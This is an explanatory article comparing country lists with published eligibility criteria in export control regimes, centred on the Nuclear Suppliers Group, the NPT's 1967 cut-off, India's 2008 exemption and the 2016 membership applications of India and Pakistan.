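# Country lists and eligibility criteria in technology control regimes

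## What is the difference between naming countries and setting criteria?

Governments restrict exports of technologies they consider dangerous in the wrong hands, such as reactor parts, rocket engines and advanced AI chips, so they need rules for deciding which foreign buyers may receive them. A country list grants or denies access by naming states. Eligibility criteria are published conditions that any state, company or facility may try to meet.

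Most control regimes in use both name countries and set criteria, and governments have argued for decades over whether particular criteria were open to every country or written with a few in mind. The longest dispute concerns nuclear trade, where supplier countries exempted India by name from one of their general rules in 2008. A newer one followed the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers for AI chip sales and transfers of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

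### Licences and supplier regimes

An export licence is a government's permission to sell abroad something that the law would otherwise bar from export. *Get your goods out of the UK*, a British government guide for exporters, explains that goods may be controlled because of their nature and possible uses or because of the market they are going to. Britain keeps a consolidated list of military items and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. According to the official guidance in *UK strategic export controls*, exporters must check the list themselves, and shipping a listed item without the right licence is a crime.

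Items that are not on the control list can still need a licence under end-use controls, which depend on who will use an item and for what. A risk that an item will be used for weapons of mass destruction can be enough to require a licence, and the British guidance names no destinations for this control. The military end-use control applies only to destinations under an arms embargo, so this rule about use includes a country list. Both controls are partly meant to prevent diversion, in which an item passes to a user or use that the exporting state has not authorised.

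Each government licenses its own exports, so a buyer refused by one can try another. To prevent this, exporting governments form supplier regimes, in which they agree on a common list of items and common conditions of sale, and each applies them under its own law. The largest is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), with 48 participating governments. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, traces it to meetings of seven supplier states that began in London in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device. India had made the plutonium for the device in a reactor supplied by Canada, using American heavy water.

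The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes itself as a voluntary association with no founding treaty, formal secretariat or general budget, and says that national licensing officers, rather than the group, approve or deny exports. Participating governments tell one another when they refuse to license a dual-use item, and a government that later receives the same request consults the one that refused before approving it. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a new member or a rule change. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries founded in 1987, has 35 member states and works in much the same way.

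### Receiving and joining

Governments in a supplier regime decide separately whether their exporters may sell to an outside country and whether its government may join them in writing the rules.

Nuclear trade sets fairly exact conditions for recipients. A state that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state and wants fuel or reactor parts must promise not to use them for explosives, guard them to an agreed standard and accept limits on passing them on. It must also have full-scope safeguards, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all nuclear material in the country. Participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), most of which import nuclear goods, give one another the same assurances that they demand from outsiders. Partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have affirmed that membership does not entitle them to another partner's technology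 or oblige them to supply it.

Membership lets a country shape the control lists, see notices of refused exports and withhold its consent from new applicants. India's case shows how much decisions on membership and supply can differ. Since 2008 suppliers have been free to sell it civil nuclear goods without full-scope safeguards, yet it remains outside the NSG. In June 2026 its prime minister was still seeking support for membership, in Bratislava, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Conversely, India has been a partner in the missile regime since 2016, but this does not entitle it to rockets from any other country.

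A government can also follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines without joining the group, by declaring in a letter to the head of the IAEA that it will do so. The group's *Adherence* page lists six states that have made this declaration: Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. The group does not verify these declarations, and they confer "no rights or privileges".

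Approving a sale and admitting a new member require different evidence. A supplier considering a sale needs to know whether the buyer will divert the item. Before admitting a new member, governments need to know whether the candidate will police its own exporters and keep other members' secrets. A small state with one well-inspected reactor could satisfy any supplier but have little to offer as a member. A large exporter might be worth admitting even if its uninspected weapons programme gave suppliers reason to doubt it as a buyer.

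### Lists, tests and the forms between them

Britain's *Open general export licence* for dual-use goods going to EU member states is close to a pure country list. It gives standing permission for exports to named destinations, so an exporter only needs to check whether the country is listed. One change note records the addition of Iceland without giving a reason. A list is closed if it has neither a stated test nor a procedure for joining or leaving it.

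A regime based purely on eligibility criteria would name no countries. The authority would publish a condition, and any country that met it would have access. The requirement of full-scope safeguards works this way, since any state can sign the agreement with the IAEA and open its facilities to inspection.

Three forms mix the two approaches. In one, officials apply a test and publish the names of the states that pass. The result looks like a country list, but the test justifies it as long as someone keeps rerunning the test. The British licence partly takes this form because its list follows EU membership, and so relies on the EU's own procedure for admitting members. Britain included Iceland, which is not an EU member, by a separate decision.

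Governments may instead publish factors that they will weigh, without a pass mark. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page gives five for would-be members:

- the ability to supply controlled items, transit included;
- adherence to the guidelines;
- a domestic export control system with legal force;
- membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement, with full compliance;
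- support for international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

In a 2011 paper to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), described by the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, the US government pointed out that the group's procedures oblige governments only to consider the membership factors. On that reading, a candidate could lack one and still join. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is looser still, since its *Membership* page lists only what partners "tend to consider". A candidate for either regime can meet every item on the list and still not know whether it has done enough.

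The last mixed form is the tailored criterion, a condition written in general terms that only chosen states can meet. Trade lawyers have developed tests for detecting such criteria, and diplomats often allege that they are being used. In December 2016, Pakistan alleged that draft entry terms for states outside the NPT simply restated India's exemption, as Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017) reported.

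### The 1967 date

The best-known general condition that only a fixed set of countries can meet is in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is available from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty divides its parties into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states undertake not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them (Article I). All other parties undertake not to acquire them (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards (Article III). In return they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and every party promises to facilitate trade in it (Article IV). All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI). The supplier regimes grew from Article III.2, which bars every party from providing nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state without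 safeguards.

Article IX.3 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the privileged class, nuclear-weapon states, as those that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The definition names no countries, but the first governments signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, when it was already known which states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. No other state could qualify later, whatever it did. Nor could any of the five lose that status by disarming, because it would still have exploded a device before 1967. Changing the date would take an amendment, and under Article VIII.2 an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

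India objected to this division before the cut-off date was set. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, India and other non-aligned states pressed for a balanced and non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 because the American and Soviet drafts constrained everyone else but put few limits on the drafters' own arsenals. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* describes a similar later complaint, that the cut-off split the world into haves and have-nots and legitimized the further growth of the five existing arsenals.

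If the drafters had left the class open, any state could have entered it by exploding a nuclear bomb, and the treaty would have rewarded the act it was meant to prevent. An open criterion gives states an incentive to meet it, which is useful only when the conduct it requires is desirable. Closing the class was therefore defensible as a freeze, provided that the five made progress on their side of the bargain. That condition has held up poorly. In May 2026 a review conference of the treaty failed for the third time in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and nine states now hold nuclear weapons, compared with the five the treaty recognizes.

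The treaty's 1967 date also affects the supplier regimes. The NSG requires full-scope safeguards from non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's definition puts India and Pakistan in that class, even though both have nuclear weapons. Any state can meet the requirement on paper, but because of the date, these two could do so only by opening their weapons programmes to inspectors and disarming.

### Four questions for any regime

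It is much easier to judge how open a regime is from four details than from a label such as "criteria-based": whether the test is published, who judges whether a candidate meets it, whether passing is enough to gain access, and whether a state can lose its status for failing.

Regimes often publish only part of how they decide. The NSG publishes its guidelines and five factors, but its meetings are confidential, so an applicant may not learn why governments decided as they did.

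IAEA inspectors, who have no commercial interest in nuclear exports, judge compliance with safeguards, but each exporting government judges its own compliance with the NSG's supply rules, and no one checks its decisions. According to Reitmann, Russia relied on exceptions in the guidelines to supply fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and China did the same in 2004 for reactors in Pakistan. Other participants thought the evidence that the exceptions applied was weak in both cases, but they had nowhere to take the dispute.

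Meeting the published criteria is necessary but rarely sufficient. In 1994, after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while party to the NPT, the NSG adopted a Non-Proliferation Principle. Under it, a supplier may authorise a sale only when satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer meets every other condition. On membership, South Asian Voices' *Criteria Based Approach Will Not Help Pakistan Join NSG* argues that an applicant that met every general criterion would still need the political agreement of all existing members.

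Most regimes are weakest at withdrawing a country's status. A supplier can react quickly to a recipient's bad conduct because it decides each licence application separately, but members are harder to discipline. The MTCR has no regime-wide provisions on compliance or verification, and partners consult bilaterally when doubts arise. A member that stopped enforcing the rules could apparently veto its own removal from a body that decides everything by consensus.

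### The case for each design

Lists of countries are easy to apply. An exporter or customs officer only has to look for a name, and nobody has to assess a foreign licensing system for each shipment. A list of trusted destinations saves both sides considerable paperwork on sales that would mostly have gone through anyway. Reitmann cites figures for 2022 in which controls covered 2% of EU exports and authorities denied 0.04% of exports, about a fiftieth of the controlled share. Firms also know before signing a contract whether they may deliver.

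A government can also base a list on evidence it cannot disclose. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies attributes the confidentiality of MTCR records to the intelligence that members share. If officials learn from an intercepted message that a ministry is buying for a hidden missile programme, they can keep that country off the list without exposing their source. Under published criteria, they would have to justify the refusal publicly or find another ground for it. But this advantage depends on trust among suppliers, and Reitmann reports that NSG governments now share less with participants they regard as geopolitical competitors. Secrecy also leaves excluded states unable to tell whether intelligence or favouritism kept them out.

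Criteria give a supplier reasons for refusing a state. The state learns which requirements it failed to meet, and the supplier can defend the refusal to third parties. Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) argued for criteria after the India exemption, which it said had damaged the credibility of the whole non-proliferation regime. The NSG already defends its supply rules in this way. When developing countries call the guidelines discriminatory, it replies that almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. This is a good answer to a charge of arbitrariness, but a weaker one to a critic like India, which objects to where the rules draw the line.

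The stronger argument for criteria is that they change behaviour. A state has little reason to tighten its customs checks to get onto a list it has no way to join, but it can use a published condition to see which reform would help it qualify. One of the NSG's factors for membership is prior adherence to its guidelines. India declared its adherence on 9 May 2016 and Pakistan on 18 May, in the weeks before the group considered the question of members outside the NPT. The timing suggests that both governments were responding to the published factor, but ten years later both remain outside. This incentive works only while candidates believe that meeting the condition will be enough, and they have reason to doubt that if the regime can still veto those who meet it.

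## Why did the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempt India by name in 2008?

In the 2000s the United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and India wanted to buy foreign reactors and uranium without giving up its nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule on full-scope safeguards blocked such sales. On 6 September 2008, the 45 governments then in the group agreed to set the rule aside for India alone. They could instead have replaced it with conditions open to any nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, as a former US official proposed.

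### One rule, three excluded states

According to Kerr's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010), the United States created the group in direct response to India's 1974 test and halted its own nuclear exports to India a few years later. India maintained that the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". US officials examined whether India had broken a 1956 contract in which it had promised to use American heavy water only for peaceful purposes. They reached no conclusion, the State Department told senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2005). The reactor also ran on heavy water from elsewhere, so officials could not establish whether the American heavy water had contributed to the plutonium in the device. The two governments had also never agreed on what "peaceful purposes" covered.

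*Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (Hibbs, 2016) lists three gaps that the founders also saw in the NPT. France, a major supplier, took no part in the committee where treaty members coordinated their export lists. The treaty restricted exports of nuclear materials and equipment but not of technology. It also did not require suppliers to withhold plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium, though either process can produce bomb material.

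Even so, the group did not at first require full-scope safeguards. A supplier could sell India a reactor as long as IAEA inspectors watched that reactor, whatever India did at its other sites. Some governments proposed the stricter rule in 1977, a few in Western Europe resisted it during the 1980s, and the group adopted it in 1992. Carnegie Endowment's *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (2008) explains that this effectively ended nuclear trade with India, Pakistan and Israel.

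The rule was stricter than the treaty's condition of supply, and it applied regardless of how carefully each of the three states guarded its technology. The only exception was a "grandfather" provision for deals that predated the rule, under which Russia was building two reactors in India in 2005.

### The bargain of July 2005

Nicholas Burns, the State Department official who negotiated with India, told senators that the two obvious solutions were unavailable because recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would have fundamentally weakened the NPT, and India would not disarm to join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, 2005).

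President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh settled on something in between. In a joint statement on 18 July 2005, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes". Singh made seven commitments in return. Over the following months, US officials described the limits of those commitments to senators, partly in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Questions for the Record Submitted to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006).

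| India's commitment | Its limits |
|---|---|
| Separate civil from military nuclear facilities | India decided which facilities were civil |
| Place the civil facilities under IAEA safeguards | Military facilities stayed closed to inspectors |
| Sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access | The protocol would cover only the civil programme |
| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | The pledge was unilateral, and India would not accept ratifying the test-ban treaty as a condition |
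| Work towards a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | India could keep producing it in the meantime |
| Withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it | The pledge did not extend to states that already had it |
| Follow the guidelines of the nuclear and missile supplier regimes | India did not thereby join either regime |

Separating civilian from military facilities mattered most, because suppliers needed to know which sites they could safely sell to. US officials said in 2005 that India's plan would have to be "credible, transparent, and defensible from a nonproliferation standpoint", but they published no threshold. The plan India presented in March 2006 placed nearly two-thirds of its current and planned thermal power reactors under permanent safeguards. India kept eight home-built reactors on the military side, along with two breeder reactors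 that it said were still experimental. Breeder reactors can produce more fissile material than they use.

When the committee's chairman, Senator Richard Lugar, asked what criteria officials had applied, the State Department replied that the plan was transparent because India had made it public, that it was credible and defensible because it covered more than "a token number" of facilities, and that the safeguards were meaningful because they were permanent. Another country could have met the same standards, but officials spelled them out only after accepting India's plan, so they were more a justification than a test India might have failed.

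Other suppliers did hold India to one firm condition, that it could not withdraw facilities from IAEA inspection. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can do so under their "voluntary offer" agreements with the agency. Several governments told the United States that they would not accept such an arrangement for India, because it would amount to treating India as a sixth nuclear-weapon state. US officials agreed and insisted on permanent safeguards.

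### What the governments adopted

American diplomats took the idea to the group in October 2005. The Czech Republic, France, Russia and the United Kingdom supported it, while Argentina, China, Greece, Japan and South Korea wanted more detail and Sweden and Switzerland had reservations. The group took almost three more years to decide. Bush signed the enabling US legislation in December 2006. The group discussed a draft exemption for two days in August 2008 without agreeing on it. New Zealand's disarmament minister said in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008) that talks would resume in September on a revised text.

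On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly restated its commitments, and the governments adopted the exemption by consensus the next day. The decision appears in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008). It works in four steps:

1. The governments state their general aims, among them the widest possible implementation of the NPT, and "note the energy needs of India".
2. They take note of steps that India has "voluntarily taken", closely following the list of July 2005. By this time India had negotiated its safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board had approved on 1 August 2008.
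3. "Based on" those steps, they allow transfers to India despite the paragraphs of the guidelines that require full-scope safeguards. The permission covers both specially designed nuclear items and dual-use goods, but only for peaceful use in facilities under IAEA safeguards. All the other guidelines still apply.
4. They agree to tell one another about approved transfers to India and to consult if any of them thinks that circumstances require it. They also ask the group's chair to consult India about future changes to the guidelines.

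The list in the second step could have served as eligibility criteria, because any state outside the NPT could separate its civil and military sites, admit inspectors to the civil ones, stop testing and tighten its export controls. But Pakistan or Israel would still not have qualified for transfers by doing all of this, because the third step permits them only to India.

The negotiations also weakened the link between India's conduct and its access to nuclear trade. Under the American draft of March 2006, a government could supply India only if it was "satisfied that India continues to fully meet" its commitments. The State Department explained that each supplier would judge this for itself and bring any concerns to the group. The final text lacks that condition, so India's commitments are the basis for the exemption but not a test for each later sale. A government can still call for consultations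 or refuse a sale under its own policy.

Nuclear testing was the most contentious example. Shortly before the vote, Carnegie Endowment (2008) urged the group to rule out further supply if India tested again, and warned that only requiring consultation would be a half measure. The governments noted India's testing moratorium but specified no penalty for breaking it. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported this omission to Indian readers the following day.

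Critics thought India had given too little. The Carnegie Endowment later argued that the group should have made India formally accept at least the obligations of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, while offering it less cooperation than countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. In some respects India got more than those countries. Its bilateral agreement with the United States included assurances of fuel supply that no non-nuclear-weapon state had ever received. Robert Joseph, the US under secretary for arms control, had responded to this kind of criticism in 2005 by saying that further demands would probably make India walk away, leaving its civil reactors uninspected. His argument is a reasonable defence of accepting a modest bargain, but it does not explain why the group offered that bargain to only one state.

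### The country-neutral alternative

Robert Einhorn had been the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation from 1999 to 2001. He supported nuclear trade with India but wanted a different legal basis for it. Einhorn, in *Limiting the Damage*, proposed opening trade, except in sensitive technology such as enrichment, to any state outside the NPT that met six conditions:

- public assurances that it would neither test nuclear weapons nor produce fissile material for them;
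- IAEA safeguards on its civil facilities, including all power reactors;
- an active role in dealing with states suspected of seeking nuclear weapons;
- a strictly enforced export control system that met the highest international standards;
- work against nuclear smuggling networks, including full disclosure of its own investigations;
- protection and accounting for all sensitive nuclear material, military material included.

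Under Einhorn's plan, the US president would certify that a state met the conditions, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group would apply the same conditions when deciding on each candidate by consensus. Einhorn thought this would counter the suspicion that the United States was rewarding a friend. A general rule might also be easier to defend in the group, where he expected China to resist an exception for India alone and to press Pakistan's case.

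Einhorn's rule was partly designed around particular countries. It limited eligibility to states that were outside the NPT on a specified date, and he said openly that the date should let in India, Pakistan and Israel and keep out North Korea. Without the date, NPT members would have had a reason to leave the treaty, build weapons and then apply for trade. The NPT's 1967 cut-off used the same device. Among those three states, access would have depended on conduct, so Pakistan could not have bought reactors merely because India could, but it would have known what to change to qualify.

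India would have failed the test at first because it was still producing fissile material for weapons. Einhorn accepted this, writing that India supported an end to production in principle and could qualify "at a time of its own choosing". The Bush administration had already asked India to curtail production, but India had not agreed. Joseph told senators that making it a condition would probably be a deal-breaker. A general test strict enough to reassure other governments would therefore have delayed the deal it was meant to permit, perhaps indefinitely. If the test had been loose enough for India to pass, it would have been harder to deny Pakistan the same treatment.

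### The case for treating India separately

Lugar asked Burns why he preferred an India-specific law to country-neutral criteria. Burns replied in writing to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Congress had already created a waiver specific to South Asia for earlier sanctions, and that strategies against weapons of mass destruction should be tailored to individual states. He said India had a unique combination of a solid non-proliferation record, new commitments, growing energy needs and strategic position. He added that singling India out would assure its government that the partnership would last.

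Another state could improve its record and make new commitments, but it could not acquire India's strategic position. Burns was explaining why the United States wanted India in particular as a partner. One Carnegie Endowment account of how the administration reached its decision lists as the first premise the need to mobilise states on China's periphery to balance Chinese power. It would have been hard for any supplier regime to publish that as an eligibility criterion, especially one in which China had a veto.

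The administration also had a non-strategic argument. Joseph told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the proposal left the full-scope safeguards rule unamended. An exemption for one state kept the rule in force for everyone else, whereas general criteria would have given every state that met them a standing claim to trade. Pakistan was a particular concern because a smuggling network run from there had sold nuclear technology until 2003. But Einhorn's conditions on export controls and smuggling would have addressed that risk without naming Pakistan, so the argument is stronger against loose criteria than against criteria in general.

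India argued that its record justified special treatment. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) called the decision a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and the end of its decades of isolation. India had long described its exclusion as "nuclear apartheid". From this point of view, the exemption corrected an old injustice, and the seven commitments largely described how India already behaved.

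India's non-proliferation record was good but had flaws. The United States had imposed sanctions on two Indian scientists in 2004 over their activities in Iran, and critics still held the origins of the 1974 device against India. John Carlson of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit group, later called India "a proliferator in quite a spectacular way" (quoted in Eurasia Review's *Expansion Of NSG*). Burns claimed only that India had done well over the previous thirty years at keeping its nuclear technology from spreading, which was narrower than Singh's claim and easier to support.

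### Pakistan's objection and China's reactors

Observers had predicted Pakistan's reaction before the vote. In January 2006, the Congressional Research Service (2006) reported concern that an Indian exception could prompt China to justify supplying Pakistan. Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, had asked whether the deal would open the door to Pakistan, even unintentionally.

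Pakistan objected partly on security grounds. India had limited uranium of its own, which its power reactors and its weapons programme both needed. If it imported fuel for the reactors, it could keep more domestic uranium for weapons. The National Command Authority, Pakistan's top nuclear decision-making body, made this argument in a statement that Eurasia Review quotes. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, had told senators in 2006 that nothing in the initiative would "directly enhance" India's military capability. Safeguards can support that assurance, since inspectors can check that imported fuel stays in civil reactors, but they don't address Pakistan's objection because inspectors don't monitor the domestic uranium that India could use for weapons.

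The other complaint was unequal treatment. Pacific Forum reports calls in Islamabad for a similar exception, and the Pakistani analyst Saima Aman Sial argued in her Eurasia Review article for common criteria covering every nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. Pakistan stood to gain from either change. By 2015 Einhorn was making a related criticism of his own country's approach, saying it had made it look "as if we were favoring our new best friend".

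Pakistan got no exemption, but China continued to sell it reactors after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. China defended the sales as covered by an earlier deal, the kind of argument Russia had used for its reactors in India. This argument did not rely on the India exemption, and it spared China from seeking a consensus that it would probably not have obtained.

The predictions of 2006 were therefore only partly right. When China joined the group in 2004, four years before India received its exemption, it claimed that its existing reactor deal with Pakistan was exempt, so India's exemption cannot have started the practice. But it probably made the practice harder to oppose, because governments that had just set aside the safeguards rule for nuclear-armed India were badly placed to insist on it for India's rival, Pakistan.

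Evidence of wider damage is mixed. Hibbs records that non-nuclear-weapon states objected to the exemption, officially or unofficially, around the NPT review conferences of 2010 and 2015. Many saw it as powerful states putting expediency before principle. Tellis (2023) concludes that the non-proliferation regime survived the agreement and that relations between India and the United States were transformed. The two accounts are compatible, because a regime can keep its members after losing some of their trust. Tellis adds that fifteen years after the exemption, India had still not removed the obstacles to buying American reactors.

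### The 2011 enrichment and reprocessing criteria

The 2008 exemption did not give India an unqualified right to enrichment and reprocessing technology. It kept "sensitive exports" subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the group's guidelines, which then called for restraint but did not set out a full list of conditions. The group could therefore narrow India's access by changing those two paragraphs, without reopening the exemption.

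In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted criteria for enrichment and reprocessing exports that included membership of the NPT. The criteria named no country, but India could not meet them without disarming. Indian officials saw them as taking back part of what the group had granted in 2008. Supporters of the criteria could reply that the 2008 text had already held back these exports.

The 2011 change made little practical difference to India's trade with the United States. The State Department had told senators in 2005 that "full" civil nuclear cooperation would exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States did not export to any country. India objected more strongly to what the change meant for its standing. In 2008 the suppliers had allowed civil nuclear trade with India even though it was outside the NPT, but in 2011 they made NPT membership a condition for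 the most sensitive part of that trade.

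## Could one set of membership criteria have covered both India and Pakistan?

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, almost eight years after its exemption, and Pakistan applied nine days later. No nuclear-armed state outside the NPT had applied before. Member governments disagreed over whether to judge India on its own record or first set conditions for all such states. A diplomat acting for the group's chair drafted common criteria within seven months, so a single set could at least be written. But the conditions chosen would largely decide who qualified, and all 48 governments had to agree on them.

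### Factors to be considered

For its first eighteen years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had no formal test for membership, and a state that followed its guidelines counted as a member. *NSG Membership for India and Pakistan* (Qutab 2019) traces the five membership factors to procedures that the group's governments adopted in 1993.

The governments last agreed on the wording in 2001, at a meeting in Aspen, according to IDSA's *India and NSG*. The fourth factor accepts a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty in place of the NPT. It also includes full-scope safeguards "as appropriate", a phrase that allows for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which do not have them.

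Hibbs points out that the group has never said a candidate must meet any particular factor, and it has admitted states that fell short on some. Qutab notes that Austria and Estonia are members without being nuclear suppliers, and Cyprus and Malta may matter mainly for the goods that pass through their ports. According to Balachandran's *India and the NSG Membership* (2016), China had not formally declared its adherence when it applied.

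China nevertheless argued in 2016 that NPT membership was a "mandatory standard". The text does not support this reading, although the fact that all 48 current participants belong to the treaty gives it some weight.

### Members from outside the treaty

France helped found the group in 1975 but did not join the NPT until 1992. The other suppliers wanted it inside partly so that it would observe the treaty's ban on helping other states obtain nuclear weapons. Hibbs sees the same reasoning among governments that support India today. But France had tested a weapon before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it could later join the NPT and keep its arsenal, which India cannot do, and the other suppliers expected France to join. France also entered the group long before it had any membership factors.

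Argentina joined the group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996, both before joining the NPT. They qualified under the regional-treaty alternative as parties to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Hibbs, every government that has entered the group since France joined the NPT was either already in the NPT or had first concluded a full-scope safeguards agreement. The Argentine and Brazilian cases therefore show that a candidate can enter without belonging to the NPT if it accepts equivalent limits, which India and Pakistan refuse to do. The group has never admitted a state that has nuclear weapons and cannot join the NPT while keeping them.

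Qutab considers whether India or Pakistan could use the Treaty of Tlatelolco to claim that it meets the fourth factor. The treaty has protocols for nuclear-weapon states, and because it is older than the NPT, it does not use the NPT's definition of them. Either country could therefore declare that it observes those protocols. Qutab doubts that this would help. After both tested weapons in 1998, the UN Security Council stated that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state.

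Suppliers considered India and Pakistan together in 1976, when Britain proposed admitting both to their group along with Iran and Brazil. Some governments thought that including states outside the treaty would show developing countries that the group was not a cartel, while others warned that it would change the group's character. The suppliers dropped the proposal because more members would have complicated the negotiations on the first guidelines.

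### Proposals from 2011 to early 2016

The United States endorsed India's membership in November 2010 and circulated a discussion paper to the group before its June 2011 meeting. IDSA's *Why India should apply for NSG membership* acknowledges that India then fell short on two of the five membership factors, because it was neither an NPT party nor a formally recognised adherent to the guidelines. According to The Hindu's *It is sure India will place more facilities under IAEA safeguards*, the American paper set out two ways around this problem. Governments could rewrite the factors to "accurately describe" India's position, or treat the existing factors as optional and admit India by consensus on its record.

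Rewriting the factors to fit India would have produced a criterion tailored to one country. Treating them as optional would have been more candid, but it would have left other applicants without a standard to aim for. Neither approach would have helped Pakistan much. IDSA reports that most members favoured treating the factors as optional.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed a real test in May 2011. His fourteen conditions, which the Carnegie Endowment published, would have applied to any state outside the NPT. They fall into five areas:

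- **Treaty duties:** comply with the NPT's articles on not spreading nuclear weapons, safeguarding exports and negotiating disarmament.
- **Inspection:** make all new facilities outside existing military sites eligible for IAEA safeguards, ratify an additional protocol and not be in material breach of a safeguards agreement.
- **Exports:** put the group's guidelines into law with penalties, sell listed items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they have full-scope safeguards and an additional protocol, share information about refused sales of unlisted goods, and adhere to the missile regime's rules.
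- **Testing:** sign and ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and observe a moratorium until it enters into force.
- **Wider commitments:** carry out binding UN resolutions on proliferation and terrorism, join two conventions on nuclear security and terrorism, and agree to immediate talks on a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons.

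Goldschmidt made the testing condition easier to accept by tying it to other countries' actions. An applicant's ratification would take effect only once the United States and China had ratified, and a test by another state in the region could justify withdrawal. He conceded that existing members might not meet every condition, but thought it legitimate to ask more of states that were not accepting full-scope safeguards. In June 2011, he and Toby Dalton argued in another Carnegie Endowment article that India, Pakistan and Israel should each have to show that they shared the group's aims.

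In February 2016 Hibbs proposed more flexible criteria in a study that NSG members had requested, according to The Hindu. Member governments would set a benchmark for each factor they thought important, and a candidate that fell short could offer commitments to make up the difference. A state outside the NPT might, for example, legally bind itself to the treaty's articles on exports and disarmament. The governments would exclude a candidate that fell short on a factor they considered essential if they could not agree on a substitute.

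Hibbs thought that judging India as a special case would make consensus harder, because each government would feel free to support or oppose India's membership for reasons unrelated to nuclear exports. He also suggested that the governments first ask whether membership was necessary, since Israel had declared that it followed the guidelines without joining.

### The 2016 applications and the Seoul plenary

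India had written to the IAEA in 2008 saying that it adhered to the guidelines. Balachandran explains that the group did not recognise this as adherence because India had not asked the agency to publish the letter. India applied on 10 May 2016, the day after sending a letter in the required form. Pakistan followed the same sequence and applied on 19 May.

In May 2016, the Obama administration rejected proposals from some governments for common criteria. *Experts Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group Not to Bend the Rules* (2016), published by the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, criticised that decision on 8 June. The Nuclear Suppliers Group held its annual plenary in Seoul on 23 and 24 June. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who was handing over the chair, later said that "we came to Seoul thinking that we could take a decision" on India. The incoming South Korean chair left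 India's and Pakistan's applications off the agenda, reportedly under Chinese pressure, and the governments discussed only the "technical, legal and political aspects" of participation by states outside the NPT.

Balachandran, an Indian analyst, writes that an overwhelming majority at Seoul thought India qualified, a handful wanted common criteria before any decision, and China alone insisted on NPT membership. A South Asian Voices article making Pakistan's case puts support for criteria at 12 or more members, which would be at least a quarter of the group. The meetings were confidential, so neither count is easy to check, but on both accounts India lacked the consensus it needed.

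China then proposed a two-step approach, which its foreign ministry set out on 13 September. The group would first agree on a non-discriminatory formula for all states outside the NPT, and then consider individual applicants. The formula could have served as a common test, but China never clearly dropped its demand that applicants belong to the treaty. After a November meeting of the group, China repeated that the solution must apply to every country outside the NPT, and called the treaty the cornerstone of the group. If the formula had required NPT membership, no state could have reached the second step without disarming.

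Qutab calls China's position "pragmatic and principled". The Wire's *New Draft Proposal on NSG Membership Unlikely to Please India* (2016) describes it mainly as a way to keep India out, even if that meant excluding Pakistan too. IDSA instead suspected that China wanted Pakistan admitted so that Pakistan could buy reactor fuel on the world market. It argued that a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs 200 to 250 tonnes of natural uranium a year and that China was short of uranium itself. Qutab finds little evidence that ties with Pakistan drove Chinese policy, since China had accepted the India exemption in 2008 and had not campaigned openly for Pakistan's membership. China's statements fit all three explanations, and Beijing may have chosen them partly for that reason.

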